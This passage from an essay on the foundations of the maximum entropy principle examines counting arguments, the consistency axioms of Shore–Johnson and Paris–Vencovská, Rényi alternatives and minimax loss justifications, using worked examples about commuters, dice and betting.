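The equal weighting is the most doubtful part of the argument. Giving every sequence of tosses the same probability is mathematically the same as believing that the die is fair and the tosses are independent. If that were true, the chance that 1000 tosses average 4.5 or more would be less than 1 in 10⁷⁷, so anyone who saw such an average would have excellent reason to give up the belief. Someone using the counting argument instead keeps the belief and looks for the most numerous kind of sequence among these extremely improbable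 ones. Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that people often choose the reference distribution because it is easy to sample from, and that there is no inherent reason why the data should have come from it.

The premise is plainly right in some cases. If someone tosses a fair die in batches of 1000 for an unimaginably long time and picks out a batch that averaged 4.5, then a toss drawn at random from that batch was a six with probability 0.347. But Jaynes gives no such account of how his die came to average 4.5.

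Jaynes's view of probability suggests a reply. Equal probabilities describe what the reasoner knows, and a reasoner who knows of no connection between the tosses should not assume one. Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996) defend the equal weighting of worlds similarly in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. They assume that the knowledge base contains everything the agent knows, so any reason to favour one world would already be in it. They add that the paradoxes of indifference arise for infinite or continuous spaces, whereas each of their domains is finite.

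However, ignorance supports more than one equal weighting. One could just as well treat every *proportion* of feverish patients as equally probable. Given that the proportion is at most 30 per cent, Eric's probability of having a fever is then 0.15, half of what counting worlds gives. For the commuter, the two weightings nearly agree on the next train, since equal weight on all the permitted frequencies gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. But equal weight on frequencies leaves the share of punctual trains spread between 0.5 and 0.75 however long the run, whereas counting worlds concentrates it near a single value as the run grows.

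Bacchus and colleagues doubt that, before any evidence, one half is always a likelier share of flying birds than one third. Counting worlds favours one half because there are far more ways to pick half of a large population than a third of it. This bias can also produce confident beliefs without direct evidence. In the hepatitis example, the knowledge base does not include how common jaundice is, yet the method assigns a degree of belief of 1 to the claim that the share with jaundice is within any chosen margin of 62.3 per cent.

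The random-propensities method gives each property an unknown propensity and starts with all propensities equally likely. Unlike counting worlds, it can learn from samples, but it learns too readily. From the information that all giraffes are tall, it infers that almost everything is tall. Neither weighting is right in every case, and indifference alone cannot determine which to use. The counting argument shows that maxent follows from indifference over sequences, but we need another argument for why one should be indifferent over sequences rather than frequencies.

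### From the long run to the single case

Even with equal weights on all sequences, the concentration theorem is about frequencies, and the commuter wants a probability for tomorrow's train. The conditional limit theorem partly solves this, because it gives a probability for a single trial. That probability applies if the trial belongs to the run whose average is known. It doesn't answer Jaynes's question about the *next* toss, because when all sequences have equal weight, each face still has probability 1/6 on the next toss, whatever happened in the first thousand.

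Often there is no run of trains. The commuter may expect a delay of 5 minutes tomorrow, on a line that closes the day after. The run is then imaginary, and its length affects the answer. The result matches the maximum-entropy distribution only in the limit of an infinite run. An imagined run of two trains gives a 20-minute delay a probability of 0, and a run of one gives no answer, because no single train can be 5 minutes late.

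In 1962 Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a derivation that doesn't involve trials. In it, someone divides the total probability of 1 into n equal pieces and assigns each piece to a state at random, with all states equally likely, starting again if the result violates the constraints. The most likely outcome is the allowed distribution that the pieces can form in the most ways, so the earlier calculation applies with pieces of probability in place of trials. As n grows, this distribution approaches the maxent distribution.

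This version does not use frequencies, so it avoids the objection about single cases. Letting n go to infinity is also easier to justify here, since there is no reason to restrict beliefs to multiples of a tenth or a quarter. But the argument still assumes equal weighting, because each piece of probability must be equally likely to land in each state, independently of the others, in a procedure that is purely imaginary. A reasoner who finds that procedure a fair model of neutrality will accept the result. Another might scatter the pieces so that every *distribution* is equally likely, which leaves no most probable distribution to choose.

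## The argument from consistency axioms

The counting argument works only for someone who gives every sequence the same weight. Another argument avoids sequences and starts from conditions that any reasonable method of inference should meet, for example that the same evidence should not lead to two different conclusions. It then proves that only maxent meets them all, so anyone who prefers another method must reject at least one condition.

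Shannon's theorem has a similar form, but its axioms apply to a measure of uncertainty rather than a method of forming beliefs. Caticha credits John Shore and Rodney Johnson with the idea of putting axioms on the updating method itself.

### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Shore and Johnson published their proof in 1980. They considered methods that start from a prior distribution and move to whichever distribution fits the new constraints and minimises some function, and they left the function open. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, give a clear statement of the four axioms:

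- Uniqueness: the same evidence always leads to exactly one distribution. A commuter who knows only that rain has probability 0.7 should not end up with two rival answers.
- Invariance: a change of coordinates does not change the result. Recording delays in seconds instead of minutes should leave every belief as it was.
- System independence: if two systems are independent, it makes no difference whether one handles the evidence about them separately or together. Evidence about a die in Lima and a coin in Oslo should lead to the same beliefs either way.
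- Subset independence: it makes no difference whether one works out the probabilities within a subset of states on their own or as part of the whole. News about delays on wet days should not change how likely a delay is on a dry day.

Invariance is much weaker than representation independence, which requires the same answer under any redescription of the states. Shore and Johnson concluded that only minimizing relative entropy satisfies all four axioms. With a uniform prior, that leaves maxent as the only acceptable method.

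### Where the logarithm comes from

Subset independence requires, for example, that news about wet days not change the odds among dry ones. Each state must therefore contribute its own term, so the quantity to maximise is a sum Σ h(P(s)), or a function that ranks distributions in the same order as such a sum. With a uniform prior, nothing distinguishes the states, so h is the same for all of them.

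System independence then fixes h. Take the knowledge base with P(rain) = 0.7 and P(late) = 0.6, and let x be the probability of rain and a late train together. The four states have probabilities x, 0.7 − x, 0.6 − x and x − 0.3. At the maximum, a tiny change in x leaves the sum unchanged. If g is the derivative of h, this means

g(x) + g(x − 0.3) = g(0.7 − x) + g(0.6 − x).

Shore and Johnson's proof requires the solution to be the product of the two probabilities, x = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If g is a logarithm, the equation has this solution, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and 0.42 × 0.12 and 0.28 × 0.18 both equal 0.0504. If h is −P², so that g is −2P, the equation sets sums of probabilities equal instead of products, and its solution is x = 0.40.

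A general version of the test leaves only the logarithm. Suppose the evidence fixes the probability of every state in each of two systems, and arrange the joint probabilities in a table with one system's states as rows and the other's as columns. At the maximum, g of each entry equals a number for its row plus a number for its column. If every entry is also a product, then for a row with probability x and two columns with probabilities y and z, the difference g(xy) − g(xz) must be the same whatever x is. Differentiating with respect to x and multiplying by x gives

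xy g′(xy) = xz g′(xz).

So t g′(t) is constant, which makes g a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. Then h is −P log P, apart from a factor that sets the unit and a term that adds the same total for every distribution. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016), an introduction to statistical methods for single-molecule experiments, takes the axioms in the same order and points out that anyone who rejects Shannon's formula must give up one of them.

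### Paris and Vencovská's principles

Shore and Johnson took for granted that a method minimises something. The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská did not. In their 1990 theorem, a method can be any rule that picks one permitted distribution for each knowledge base, provided that the permitted distributions form a closed convex set. They proved that maxent is the only such rule that satisfies a list of principles, of which these are the main ones:

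| Principle | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming | Exchanging the names of states exchanges the answers and changes nothing else | If the 0.7 belongs to lateness instead of rain, the two swap places in the answer |
| Irrelevant information | Evidence purely about other matters leaves a belief alone | The odds on a chess match do not affect belief in a late train |
| Obstinacy | Learning what one already believes changes nothing | A commuter who gives a wet, late day 0.42 hears that 0.42 is correct |
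| Relativisation | Once P(A) is fixed, beliefs conditional on A depend only on evidence about cases where A is true | With rain at 0.7, news about dry days does not change the chance of a delay on a wet one |
| Open-mindedness | A possibility gets probability 0 only if the evidence forces it | A die that averages 5 can still show a one |
| Independence | Two propositions that the evidence connects only through a third are independent given the third | If on wet days the train is late with probability 0.6 and the bus with 0.5, both are late with probability 0.3 |
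| Continuity | A slight change in the evidence changes beliefs only slightly | A forecast of 0.701 leads to almost the same beliefs as one of 0.7 |

Wilmers (2015), in *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process*, considers this theorem considerably stronger than Shore and Johnson's. The principle of irrelevant information is crucial to its proof. This principle seems almost too obvious to state, but Adamčík and Wilmers (2014) write in *The Irrelevant Information Principle for Collective Probabilistic Reasoning* that almost every other method in common use violates it.

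Logical entropy, the measure that gave Jaynes's die straight-line probabilities, shows how. For a commuter who expects a delay of 5 minutes, maximising it gives probabilities of 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083 for delays of 0, 10 and 20 minutes. Suppose the commuter also hears that a chess champion has a 0.9 chance of winning a match abroad. Maximising logical entropy over the six combinations of delay and match result changes the delay probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The train also becomes certain to be on time if the champion loses. Maxent gives 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 whatever the commuter hears about chess.

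Paris (1998), in *Common Sense and Maximum Entropy*, argued that a single principle of common sense is enough to characterise maxent. The principle is a slogan of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a critic of entropy methods, that essentially similar problems should have essentially similar solutions. Hardly anyone would reject the slogan, but "essentially similar" now has to cover everything in the list of principles, because each principle in effect treats two problems as alike. Someone who doubts the independence principle can therefore accept the slogan and deny that it applies there. Paris himself limits the claim to a "rather narrow context".

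### Uffink's objection

In 1995 the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink argued that the uniqueness proofs either contain errors or rest on assumptions too strong to count as requirements of consistency. His main target was system independence, which has two readings:

- The weak reading concerns systems that the reasoner *knows* to be independent. Treating them separately or together should then give the same result.
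- The strong reading covers any two systems about which the reasoner has separate pieces of evidence. The result must then make them independent, whether or not the reasoner knows that they are.

The weak reading is hard to reject, since violating it would mean getting two answers to one problem. But Shore and Johnson's proof uses the strong reading. The derivation of the logarithm above also used it in requiring x = 0.42, because nothing in the knowledge base makes rain and lateness independent. Somazzi and Garlaschelli describe the strong reading as a hidden assumption that Shore and Johnson made inadvertently. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) gives it a separate name, "strong system independence".

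On the weak reading, the axioms permit a whole family of methods. For any number q above 0, one may maximise

U(P) = (Σ P(s)^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

or any increasing function of it. The logarithm of U is the Rényi entropy of order q, named after the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi, and it turns into Shannon's entropy as q approaches 1. It is easy to see why these entropies pass the weak test. If the joint probabilities are products, the sum of their q-th powers is the product of the two separate sums. Maximising Rényi entropy over independent distributions therefore gives the same result as maximising it for each system separately.

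The physicists Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel show in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) that uniqueness, invariance and subset independence together yield the sum over states, and that the weak form of system independence then narrows the terms to powers of the probabilities. In *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), they derive the same family from the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin's version of Shannon's axioms by replacing ordinary addition, in the rule for choices made in stages, with a more general kind. A defender of maxent therefore cannot rule out the rest of the family simply by going back to Shannon's theorem, since someone who doubts strong system independence can loosen Shannon's rule about stages as well.

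Some physicists reply that Rényi entropy fails even the uncontroversial axioms. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data* (2018) finds that it violates subset independence because it is the logarithm of a sum rather than a sum. Jizba and Korbel disagree. *Reply to "Comment on 'Rényi entropy yields artificial biases'"* (2019) concedes that their view looks right after the maximisation, but holds that the axioms apply before it. The dispute matters little for choosing beliefs, because a reasoner needs only the distribution that maximises the entropy, and taking the logarithm does not change which distribution that is.

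### What depends on the choice

The commuter's knowledge base gives rain probability 0.7 and a late train 0.6. Three members of the family complete it as follows.

| Entropy | Rain and late | Rain only | Late only | Neither | P(late) given rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.428 | 0.272 | 0.172 | 0.128 | 0.611 |
| Shannon | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.600 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.571 |

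The entropy of order 2 ranks distributions exactly as logical entropy does. A commuter who uses it becomes less confident that the train will be late after seeing rain, while one who uses the entropy of order 1/2 becomes more confident. Only Shannon's entropy leaves the belief at 0.6.

These differences are small, but they grow when the probabilities are close to 0. Adamčík and Wilmers imagine a safety expert at a fertiliser factory who gives the valve on an ammonia tank a 4 per cent chance of failing and the electric circuit that controls it a 7 per cent chance. The chance that both fail could be anything from 0 to 4 per cent. Maxent gives 0.28 per cent, order 1/2 gives about 1.2 per cent, and order 2 gives exactly 0, so a reasoner who used order 2 would be certain that the two never fail together.

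### Does ignorance of a link justify independence?

If the probability of a late train is 0.5, independence needs no axiom of its own. "Late" and "on time" are then interchangeable, so a method that is unaffected by renaming must give them equal probability whether or not it rains. Maximizing Rényi entropy of any order therefore makes rain and lateness independent. At 0.6 the two outcomes are no longer interchangeable, and independence needs a further assumption.

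The best argument for independence is that the alternatives look arbitrary. A commuter who uses the entropy of order 2 lowers the probability of a delay on seeing rain, and the only reason is that q is 2. Nothing the commuter knows about weather or trains supports the direction or size of the change. Caticha makes the same objection to all the rival entropies, which he says "induce correlations that are unwarranted".

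This is a good reason not to adopt order 2 as a default, but it gives less support to the claim that a reasoner *ought* to believe in independence. Both 0.42 and 0.40 are more definite than the evidence, which allows anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The ammonia tank shows the risk. Valves and circuits often fail for a shared reason such as a fire, and 4 per cent is about fourteen times as much as 0.28 per cent, so a cautious engineer would want the whole range.

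Adamčík and Wilmers reply to examples of this kind that the theorems assume the knowledge base contains everything the reasoner knows. An engineer who thinks about fires knows something that is missing from the knowledge base, so the example does not test the method on the evidence as stated. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but Adamčík and Wilmers also accept that real problems never meet the assumption, which makes the theorems less useful as advice to engineers.

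Physicists have had a similar dispute since 2013, when Steve Pressé and colleagues used Shore and Johnson's axioms to argue against a family of entropies proposed by Constantino Tsallis, which rank distributions as Rényi's do. Tsallis replied that the axioms are inadequate for wide classes of complex systems. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* argues that Shannon's entropy is unsuitable when the number of possible states grows faster or slower than exponentially with the size of the system, and *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) discusses applications to pairs of quantum bits and to strongly interacting atomic nuclei. But in cases like these, the physicist has reason to expect that the parts of the system are not independent. The cases show that maxent can go wrong if one leaves that knowledge out, which its defenders accept, but they don't settle which order the commuter, who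 knows of no link, should use.

### Caticha's replies

Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, accepted the weak reading and tried to reach Shannon's entropy from there. They first proved that for identical independent systems the only acceptable entropies have the form

−Σ P(s) (P(s)/Q(s))^η,

where Q is the prior and η is some number. With a uniform prior this gives the Rényi family, with order η + 1, and values of η close to 0 give relative entropy.

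Next they argued that η must be a property of the system rather than the reasoner, because people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusion. Suppose that a system on Earth and an independent system in a distant galaxy had different values of η. Treating the two together requires a single entropy with a single η, and the result matches the separate treatments only if all three values are equal. Any other system on Earth is also independent of the distant one, so it must have the same η too. So η is a universal constant. Caticha and Giffin inferred from experiment that its value is 0, because statistical mechanics works extremely well and Jaynes had shown that it amounts to inference with η = 0.

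The argument doesn't show that using order 2 is inconsistent. A reasoner who uses order 2 for everything satisfies the axiom as well as one who uses Shannon's entropy for everything, and only the appeal to physics separates them. Jaynes wanted to derive statistical mechanics from the rule of inference, but this appeal uses the success of statistical mechanics to support the rule. Success with gases near thermal equilibrium is also weak support for a rule about forming beliefs about trains. Somazzi and Garlaschelli instead estimate the order from data about each system, which doesn't help a commuter who has only two probabilities and no data.

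By 2021 Caticha had returned to the strong reading but changed what he claimed for it. He now uses two design criteria, which together determine relative entropy. The first is that information about some states should not affect probabilities conditional on non-overlapping states. The second is that two systems that are independent under the prior should stay independent when the new information does not mention a connection between them. He states that the second is "not a consistency requirement". He claims only that a reasoner who already treats the systems as independent has been given no reason to stop, not that they really are independent. He adds that science would be impossible if one could not study part of the world while neglecting the rest.

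This basis for the rule is more honest and more modest than Shore and Johnson's. Caticha can object that order 2 lacks a feature he wants, but he can no longer say that people who use it contradict themselves. His criterion also preserves only independence already in the prior, so a reasoner who starts from maxent needs a reason to begin with the uniform distribution.

### Invariance under reformulation

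*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) offers a derivation of relative entropy that does not assume strong system independence. It starts from the requirement that a method should give the same answer to equivalent forms of the same problem. The paper illustrates this requirement with the task of inferring how many people are in each room of a three-floor building.

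The first layer concerns splitting a problem and describing it more coarsely. Suppose there are 5 people on the first floor and between 7 and 12 on the other two together. Changing the 5 to a 7 should not affect conclusions about the other floors. If the evidence is only about floor totals, the answer for the floors should be the same as if the building had no rooms, and the way a floor's occupants divide among its rooms should not depend on how many there are. Trésor and colleagues prove that a method meets these conditions if and only if it minimises an f-divergence,

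Σ P(s) f(Q(s)/P(s)),

where f is a strictly convex function and Q is a reference distribution. Relative entropy is the case f = −log. They did not have to assume Q, because the conditions imply that there must be one. All f-divergences also agree with conditioning when the evidence rules out some of the states, so agreement with Bayes's rule cannot decide between them.

The second layer requires information about totals to stay separate from information about proportions. For example, we might know that one room on a floor holds twice as many people as the other two combined. If our information about the floor's total then changes from "between 7 and 12" to "exactly 14", the inferred proportions should not change. This restricts f to powers and the logarithm, which gives the α-divergences. With a uniform Q these correspond to the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, so order 2 is still allowed.

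The third layer excludes it, leaving only relative entropy. Trésor and colleagues call this layer's requirement moment–distribution independence, and it extends the second layer to weighted totals. For example, the total rent for a house is the number of people in each room times the rent per person, summed over the rooms. The method should process the total rent separately from how the rent divides among the rooms, for every possible set of positive weights, and its answers must agree when the same evidence fits several sets of weights.

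In the paper's informal version of the axiom, changing the total rent should leave the inferred ratios between rooms unchanged. Taken literally, this would rule out maxent as well, because raising a die's average from 3.5 to 4.5 changes the odds of a six against a one from even to more than six to one. The proof relies on the narrower condition that, once a reasoner has taken in some averages, the resulting distribution can serve as the prior for whatever comes next. Trésor and colleagues note that their axiom implies transitivity, which the information theorist Imre Csiszár had used in 1991 to single out relative entropy.

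The commuter's knowledge base shows how order 2 fails this condition. Using both probabilities at once gives a wet, late day probability 0.40. Using the forecast first gives each of the two wet states probability 0.35 and each of the two dry states 0.15. If this distribution then becomes the prior, and the probability of a late train is added while the one for rain is kept, the order-2 divergence, Σ P(s)²/Q(s), is smallest when a wet, late day has probability 0.42. Relative entropy gives 0.42 both ways.

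Someone who doubts maxent can accept the first two layers and decline this requirement without contradiction. Trésor and colleagues present it as one more case of invariance under reformulation, but splitting a building into floors or ignoring the rooms still describes the same people, whereas multiplying by rent produces a different quantity. The paper has to add such transformations to its framework as a separate step. A doubter can avoid the clash between 0.40 and 0.42 by going back to the original prior every time and taking in all the evidence together, which always gives 0.40.

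How much that matters depends on what the doubter uses entropy for. It makes no difference to someone drawing conclusions from a fixed knowledge base, who has all the evidence at hand. It matters a great deal to someone who updates beliefs over time, because the current distribution no longer sums up what they have learned and they must keep a record of every constraint. Bayesians normally expect to use today's conclusions as tomorrow's prior, as conditioning allows. The theorem is therefore a much better argument for minimum relative entropy updating than for maxent as a way of filling gaps in a knowledge base.

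The answer is still 0.42, although none of the three layers includes a condition on independent systems, because the uniform distribution over the four states already makes rain and lateness independent and relative entropy preserves this. The uniform starting point needs a further condition, invariance under relabelling the states. Trésor and colleagues identify that condition with the principle of indifference and describe it as "a definite logical commitment" rather than a neutral choice. The condition is available only when there are finitely many states, since a general continuous space has no distribution that counts as uniform.

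## The argument from limiting the worst expected loss

The axioms in the last section concern how a method's answers fit together. Another defence of maxent concerns the losses that can result from relying on those answers. It treats the choice of a probability distribution as a move in a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who picks the true probabilities from those that fit the evidence so as to make the reasoner's expected loss as large as possible. If the loss is logarithmic, the reasoner keeps this worst expected loss as small as possible by choosing the maxent distribution.

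### A game against Nature

Suppose the commuter states probabilities P for tomorrow's delay and receives a loss of −log P(s), where s is the delay that occurs. The loss is 0 if P(s) is 1, 1 bit if it is 0.5, and infinite if it is 0. If the true probabilities are Q, the expected loss is the entropy of Q, H(Q), plus the relative entropy of Q to P. The commuter therefore does best by stating Q, which gives an expected loss of H(Q). So entropy is the expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities.

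The commuter knows only that the average delay is 5 minutes. Every distribution with that average is a mixture of two extremes. One assigns probabilities of 0.75, 0 and 0.25 to delays of 0, 10 and 20 minutes, and the other assigns them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Expected loss varies linearly between the two extremes, so the worst case is always one of them.

| Commuter's probabilities | Expected loss if 0.75, 0, 0.25 is true (bits) | Expected loss if 0.5, 0.5, 0 is true (bits) | Worst case (bits) |
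| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 (maxent) | 1.300 | 1.300 | 1.300 |
| 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.259 | 1.339 | 1.339 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.383 | 1.237 | 1.383 |
| 1/3 each | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | infinite | 1 | infinite |

The minimax theorem generalises the top row. If the permitted distributions form a closed convex set and there are finitely many states, the maxent distribution is the only one with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The Danish mathematician Flemming Topsøe discovered the connection and, in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (1979), presented a game as the basis of the maximum entropy principle. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, remark that the result attracted little attention for two decades. They also stress that the player may choose any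 distribution, including one that contradicts the evidence. The theorem also proves that the best choice fits the evidence.

When the evidence fixes the average of f, the average of log P(s) for the maxent distribution P depends only on that fixed average, as in the earlier proof that P has the most entropy. The expected loss of P is therefore H(P), whichever permitted distribution is true. If the commuter chooses a different distribution R, its expected loss when P is true is H(P) plus the relative entropy of P to R, so its worst expected loss is more than H(P). When the evidence only bounds the average of f, the expected loss of P can vary, but it never exceeds H(P).

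The maxent probabilities for Jaynes's die give an expected loss of 1.614 nats, even if the die shows only fours and fives. Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, points out that someone who uses them knows in advance how well the predictions will do on average, though the probabilities may be wrong.

Jaynes did not believe in true probabilities, so he could object to a game in which Nature chooses them. But part of the result holds without them. The loss on each train depends only on its delay, so over any run of trains whose delays average exactly 5 minutes, the maxent commuter loses an average of 1.300 bits per train.

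The game and the entropy rule can give different answers when the permitted set is not convex. If a coin's chance of heads is known to be either 0.1 or 0.95, the entropy rule selects 0.1. Grünwald calls this "a dangerous guess". If the chance is really 0.95, the expected loss is 2.19 nats. Believing 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.693 nats in either case, which is the lowest worst-case expected loss the player can achieve, although the evidence excludes 0.5 as the chance. The game also breaks the earlier tie between two distributions under which A and B are independent. The cautious choice is their equal mixture, under which A and B are not independent.

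### Betting at equal odds

In repeated betting at fixed odds, logarithmic loss determines how fast the bettor's capital grows. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on the three delays, each costing 1 unit and paying 3 if it wins. Before each train, the commuter divides all their capital among the tickets. If they put a fraction P(s) on the delay s that occurs, their capital is multiplied by 3P(s).

For a single bet, putting everything on the most probable delay gives the highest expected payout. Over repeated bets, a gambler who does this loses everything the first time a different delay occurs. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by some factor, so long-run growth depends on the average of log P(s). By the law of large numbers, a gambler with a higher expected value of log P(s) almost certainly ends up exponentially richer. This is Kelly gambling, named after the engineer John Kelly. If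 the true probabilities are known, the best policy is to split the money in proportion to them.

If only the average delay is known, the maxent split gives the highest guaranteed growth rate, log 3 − 1.300 = 0.285 bits, or about 22 per cent per train. With a split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a gambler's capital would grow by 15 per cent per train in one extreme case and 27 per cent in the other. After a hundred trains, this gambler would have about a three-hundredth of the maxent gambler's money in the first case, but more than the maxent gambler in the second.

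This result depends on equal payouts. If a ticket on a punctual train pays 2 units and a ticket on either of the two delays pays 4, the split with the highest guaranteed growth is 0.643, 0.214 and 0.143. This is the distribution with the least relative entropy to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the probabilities at which each ticket would be a fair bet. The cautious bet changes even if the bookmaker set the payouts at random, which would be no reason to change one's beliefs about the trains. So the cautious bet need not match one's degrees of belief, and treating them as the same requires a reason to choose the game with equal payouts.

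Logarithmic loss also measures message length. An efficient code gives a state with probability P(s) a codeword of about −log₂ P(s) bits, so the maxent distribution yields the code with the shortest worst-case average length. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) call this problem the Code Length Game and consider its equilibrium a more basic principle than maxent.

### Worst case or average case

It isn't clear why a reasoner should care most about the worst case. Suppose the only evidence is that the chance of rain is between 0.7 and 1. Someone who believes in rain to degree 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 nats if the chance is 0.7 and 0.357 if rain is certain. Someone who believes it to degree 0.85, the midpoint, has expected losses of 0.683 and 0.163 respectively. The worst case for both is a chance of 0.7, where a belief of 0.7 has the lower expected loss, so 0.7 is the cautious belief.

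But the midpoint, 0.85, has a lower expected loss whenever the chance is above 0.781, which is true in nearly three quarters of the interval. If every chance in the interval were equally probable, the average expected loss would be 0.423 nats for believing 0.85 and 0.484 for believing 0.7. Some objective Bayesians prefer this kind of answer. *Invariant Equivocation* shows that the version defended by the philosopher George Masterton amounts to choosing the centre of mass of the permitted distributions. For the rain this is 0.85, and for the commuter's delays it is 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

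A defender of maxent can correctly answer that nothing in the evidence makes all the chances in the interval equally probable, but nothing in it suggests that Nature is hostile either. Preparing for the best counter-move makes sense in a real game because an opponent gains from one's losses. The weather gains nothing. Grünwald and Dawid take no side. They say that someone who already accepts the worst-case rule may see the theorem as a justification of maxent, and warn that all such rules have problems of their own.

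### A default loss function

Most people do not reinvest their whole fortune on the next train, so the argument also needs a reason to use logarithmic loss elsewhere. Williamson argues that we usually form beliefs without knowing which decisions they will guide. We therefore need a default loss function, one that it is reasonable to anticipate when nothing is known about the actual losses. He places five conditions on it:

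- Fully believing what turns out to be true costs nothing.
- The loss increases strictly as the belief in what turns out to be true decreases from 1 to 0.
- The loss depends only on that belief, and not on how the reasoner divided the rest among the alternatives.
- When two matters are independent according to the reasoner's beliefs, the loss on both together is the sum of the separate losses.
- The loss on a proposition does not depend on which set of alternatives it belongs to.

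These conditions imply that the loss is −k log P, where k is a positive constant. The logarithm comes from the condition on independent matters. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 0.7 to rain and 0.9 to the chess champion winning, and treats the two as independent. The reasoner then gives 0.63 to both happening. If f(x) is the loss for having believed the truth to degree x, then f(0.63) must equal f(0.7) + f(0.9). The same must hold for all such pairs, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). Only multiples of the logarithm satisfy both this equation and the first two conditions.

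The third condition is open to doubt. Suppose two forecasters both give a probability of 0.6 that a train will be punctual. One divides the remaining 0.4 equally between the two delays, while the other puts it all on 10 minutes. If the train is punctual, logarithmic loss penalises them equally. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, gives the first forecaster 0.24 and the second 0.32. Someone who thinks the second forecaster was more wrong will reject the condition.

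The idea of a default loss is also questionable. Knowing nothing about the decisions a belief will guide doesn't imply that their losses will be local and additive. Choosing a loss function to represent this ignorance is like choosing equal probabilities to represent ignorance about states, and it needs justification just as much.

### Other losses, other entropies

Grünwald and Dawid extend the minimax theorem to other losses. For any decision problem, they define the entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss that someone who knew it to be true could achieve. Under broad conditions, maximising this generalised entropy leads to the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss. For the commuter who knows that the average delay is 5 minutes, four losses lead to four different distributions.

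| Loss | Entropy to maximise | Resulting probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | Shannon's entropy | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 |
| Brier score | 1 − Σ P(s)² | 0.583, 0.333, 0.083 |
| 1 for a wrong guess at the delay, 0 for a right one | 1 − the highest probability | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Squared difference between predicted and actual minutes | Variance | 0.75, 0, 0.25 |

The entropy for the Brier score is logical entropy, and maximizing it for Jaynes's die gave the straight-line probabilities 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. These probabilities are the cautious choice under the Brier score, but under logarithmic loss the cautious choice is the maxent probabilities.

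| Probabilities for the die | Worst expected logarithmic loss (nats) | Worst expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maxent | 1.614 | 0.823 |
| Straight line | 1.942 | 0.776 |

The choice of loss also explains why maxent never excludes a face that the evidence leaves possible. Logarithmic loss is infinite when a face given probability 0 comes up, while the Brier score never exceeds 2. Minimizing the worst expected Brier score can therefore give possible faces probability 0, as it does for ones and twos when the average is 5.

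Maxent can be an incautious guide to action because it limits expected surprise, which can be a poor way to limit harm. Suppose a farmer knows only that the chance of rain is at least 0.7. Covering the hay costs 8, and rain on uncovered hay costs 10. A farmer who adopts maxent's degree of belief, 0.7, expects to lose 7 by leaving the hay uncovered, and so leaves it. But if rain is certain, this choice costs 10, while covering the hay never costs more than 8, so a cautious farmer covers it. For this decision, the generalised entropy is 10 times the chance of rain, up to a maximum of 8. It is greatest when the chance is 0.8 or more, so maximising it leads the farmer to cover the hay.

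### One argument for all three norms

Objective Bayesians usually defend the structural norm as a way to avoid bets that guarantee a loss, the evidential norm as a way to avoid long-run losses, and equivocation as a way to minimize worst-case expected logarithmic loss. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Landes and Williamson (2013) try to derive all three norms from logarithmic loss.

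Landes and Williamson do not assume that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A belief function may assign any numbers from 0 to 1 to propositions, as long as they never sum to more than 1 over a partition and sum to exactly 1 over at least one partition. A partition is a set of mutually exclusive propositions that cover every possibility. They then calculate the expected logarithmic loss for each partition and take a weighted sum. Every proposition must belong to some partition with a positive weight, so that the total includes every belief.

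They prove that the belief function with the smallest worst-case total is a probability distribution, fits the evidence (provided that the permitted set includes its own boundary) and maximises a weighted sum of entropies. Beliefs that violate the laws of probability incur avoidable loss. For example, someone who believes in rain to degree 0.6 and in no rain to degree 0.3 could raise either belief by 0.1, which would reduce the loss if that proposition were true and leave it unchanged if it were false. Landes and Williamson regard the rule about scale as a convention, but the argument needs it. Logarithmic loss penalises only weak belief in truths, so without the rule someone could believe every proposition, contradictions included, to degree 1 and incur no loss.

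The weighted entropy usually differs from Shannon's, which counts only the partition into individual states. Suppose there are four states, numbered 1 to 4, and the evidence is that the average number is 1.7. The last column shows what happens to the fourth state after someone adds an unrelated proposition to the language, which splits every state in two.

| Partitions that count | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 4 after the addition |
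| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, equally | 0.533 | 0.284 | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Only those with two members | 0.519 | 0.301 | 0.141 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Only the individual states (maxent) | 0.549 | 0.264 | 0.127 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

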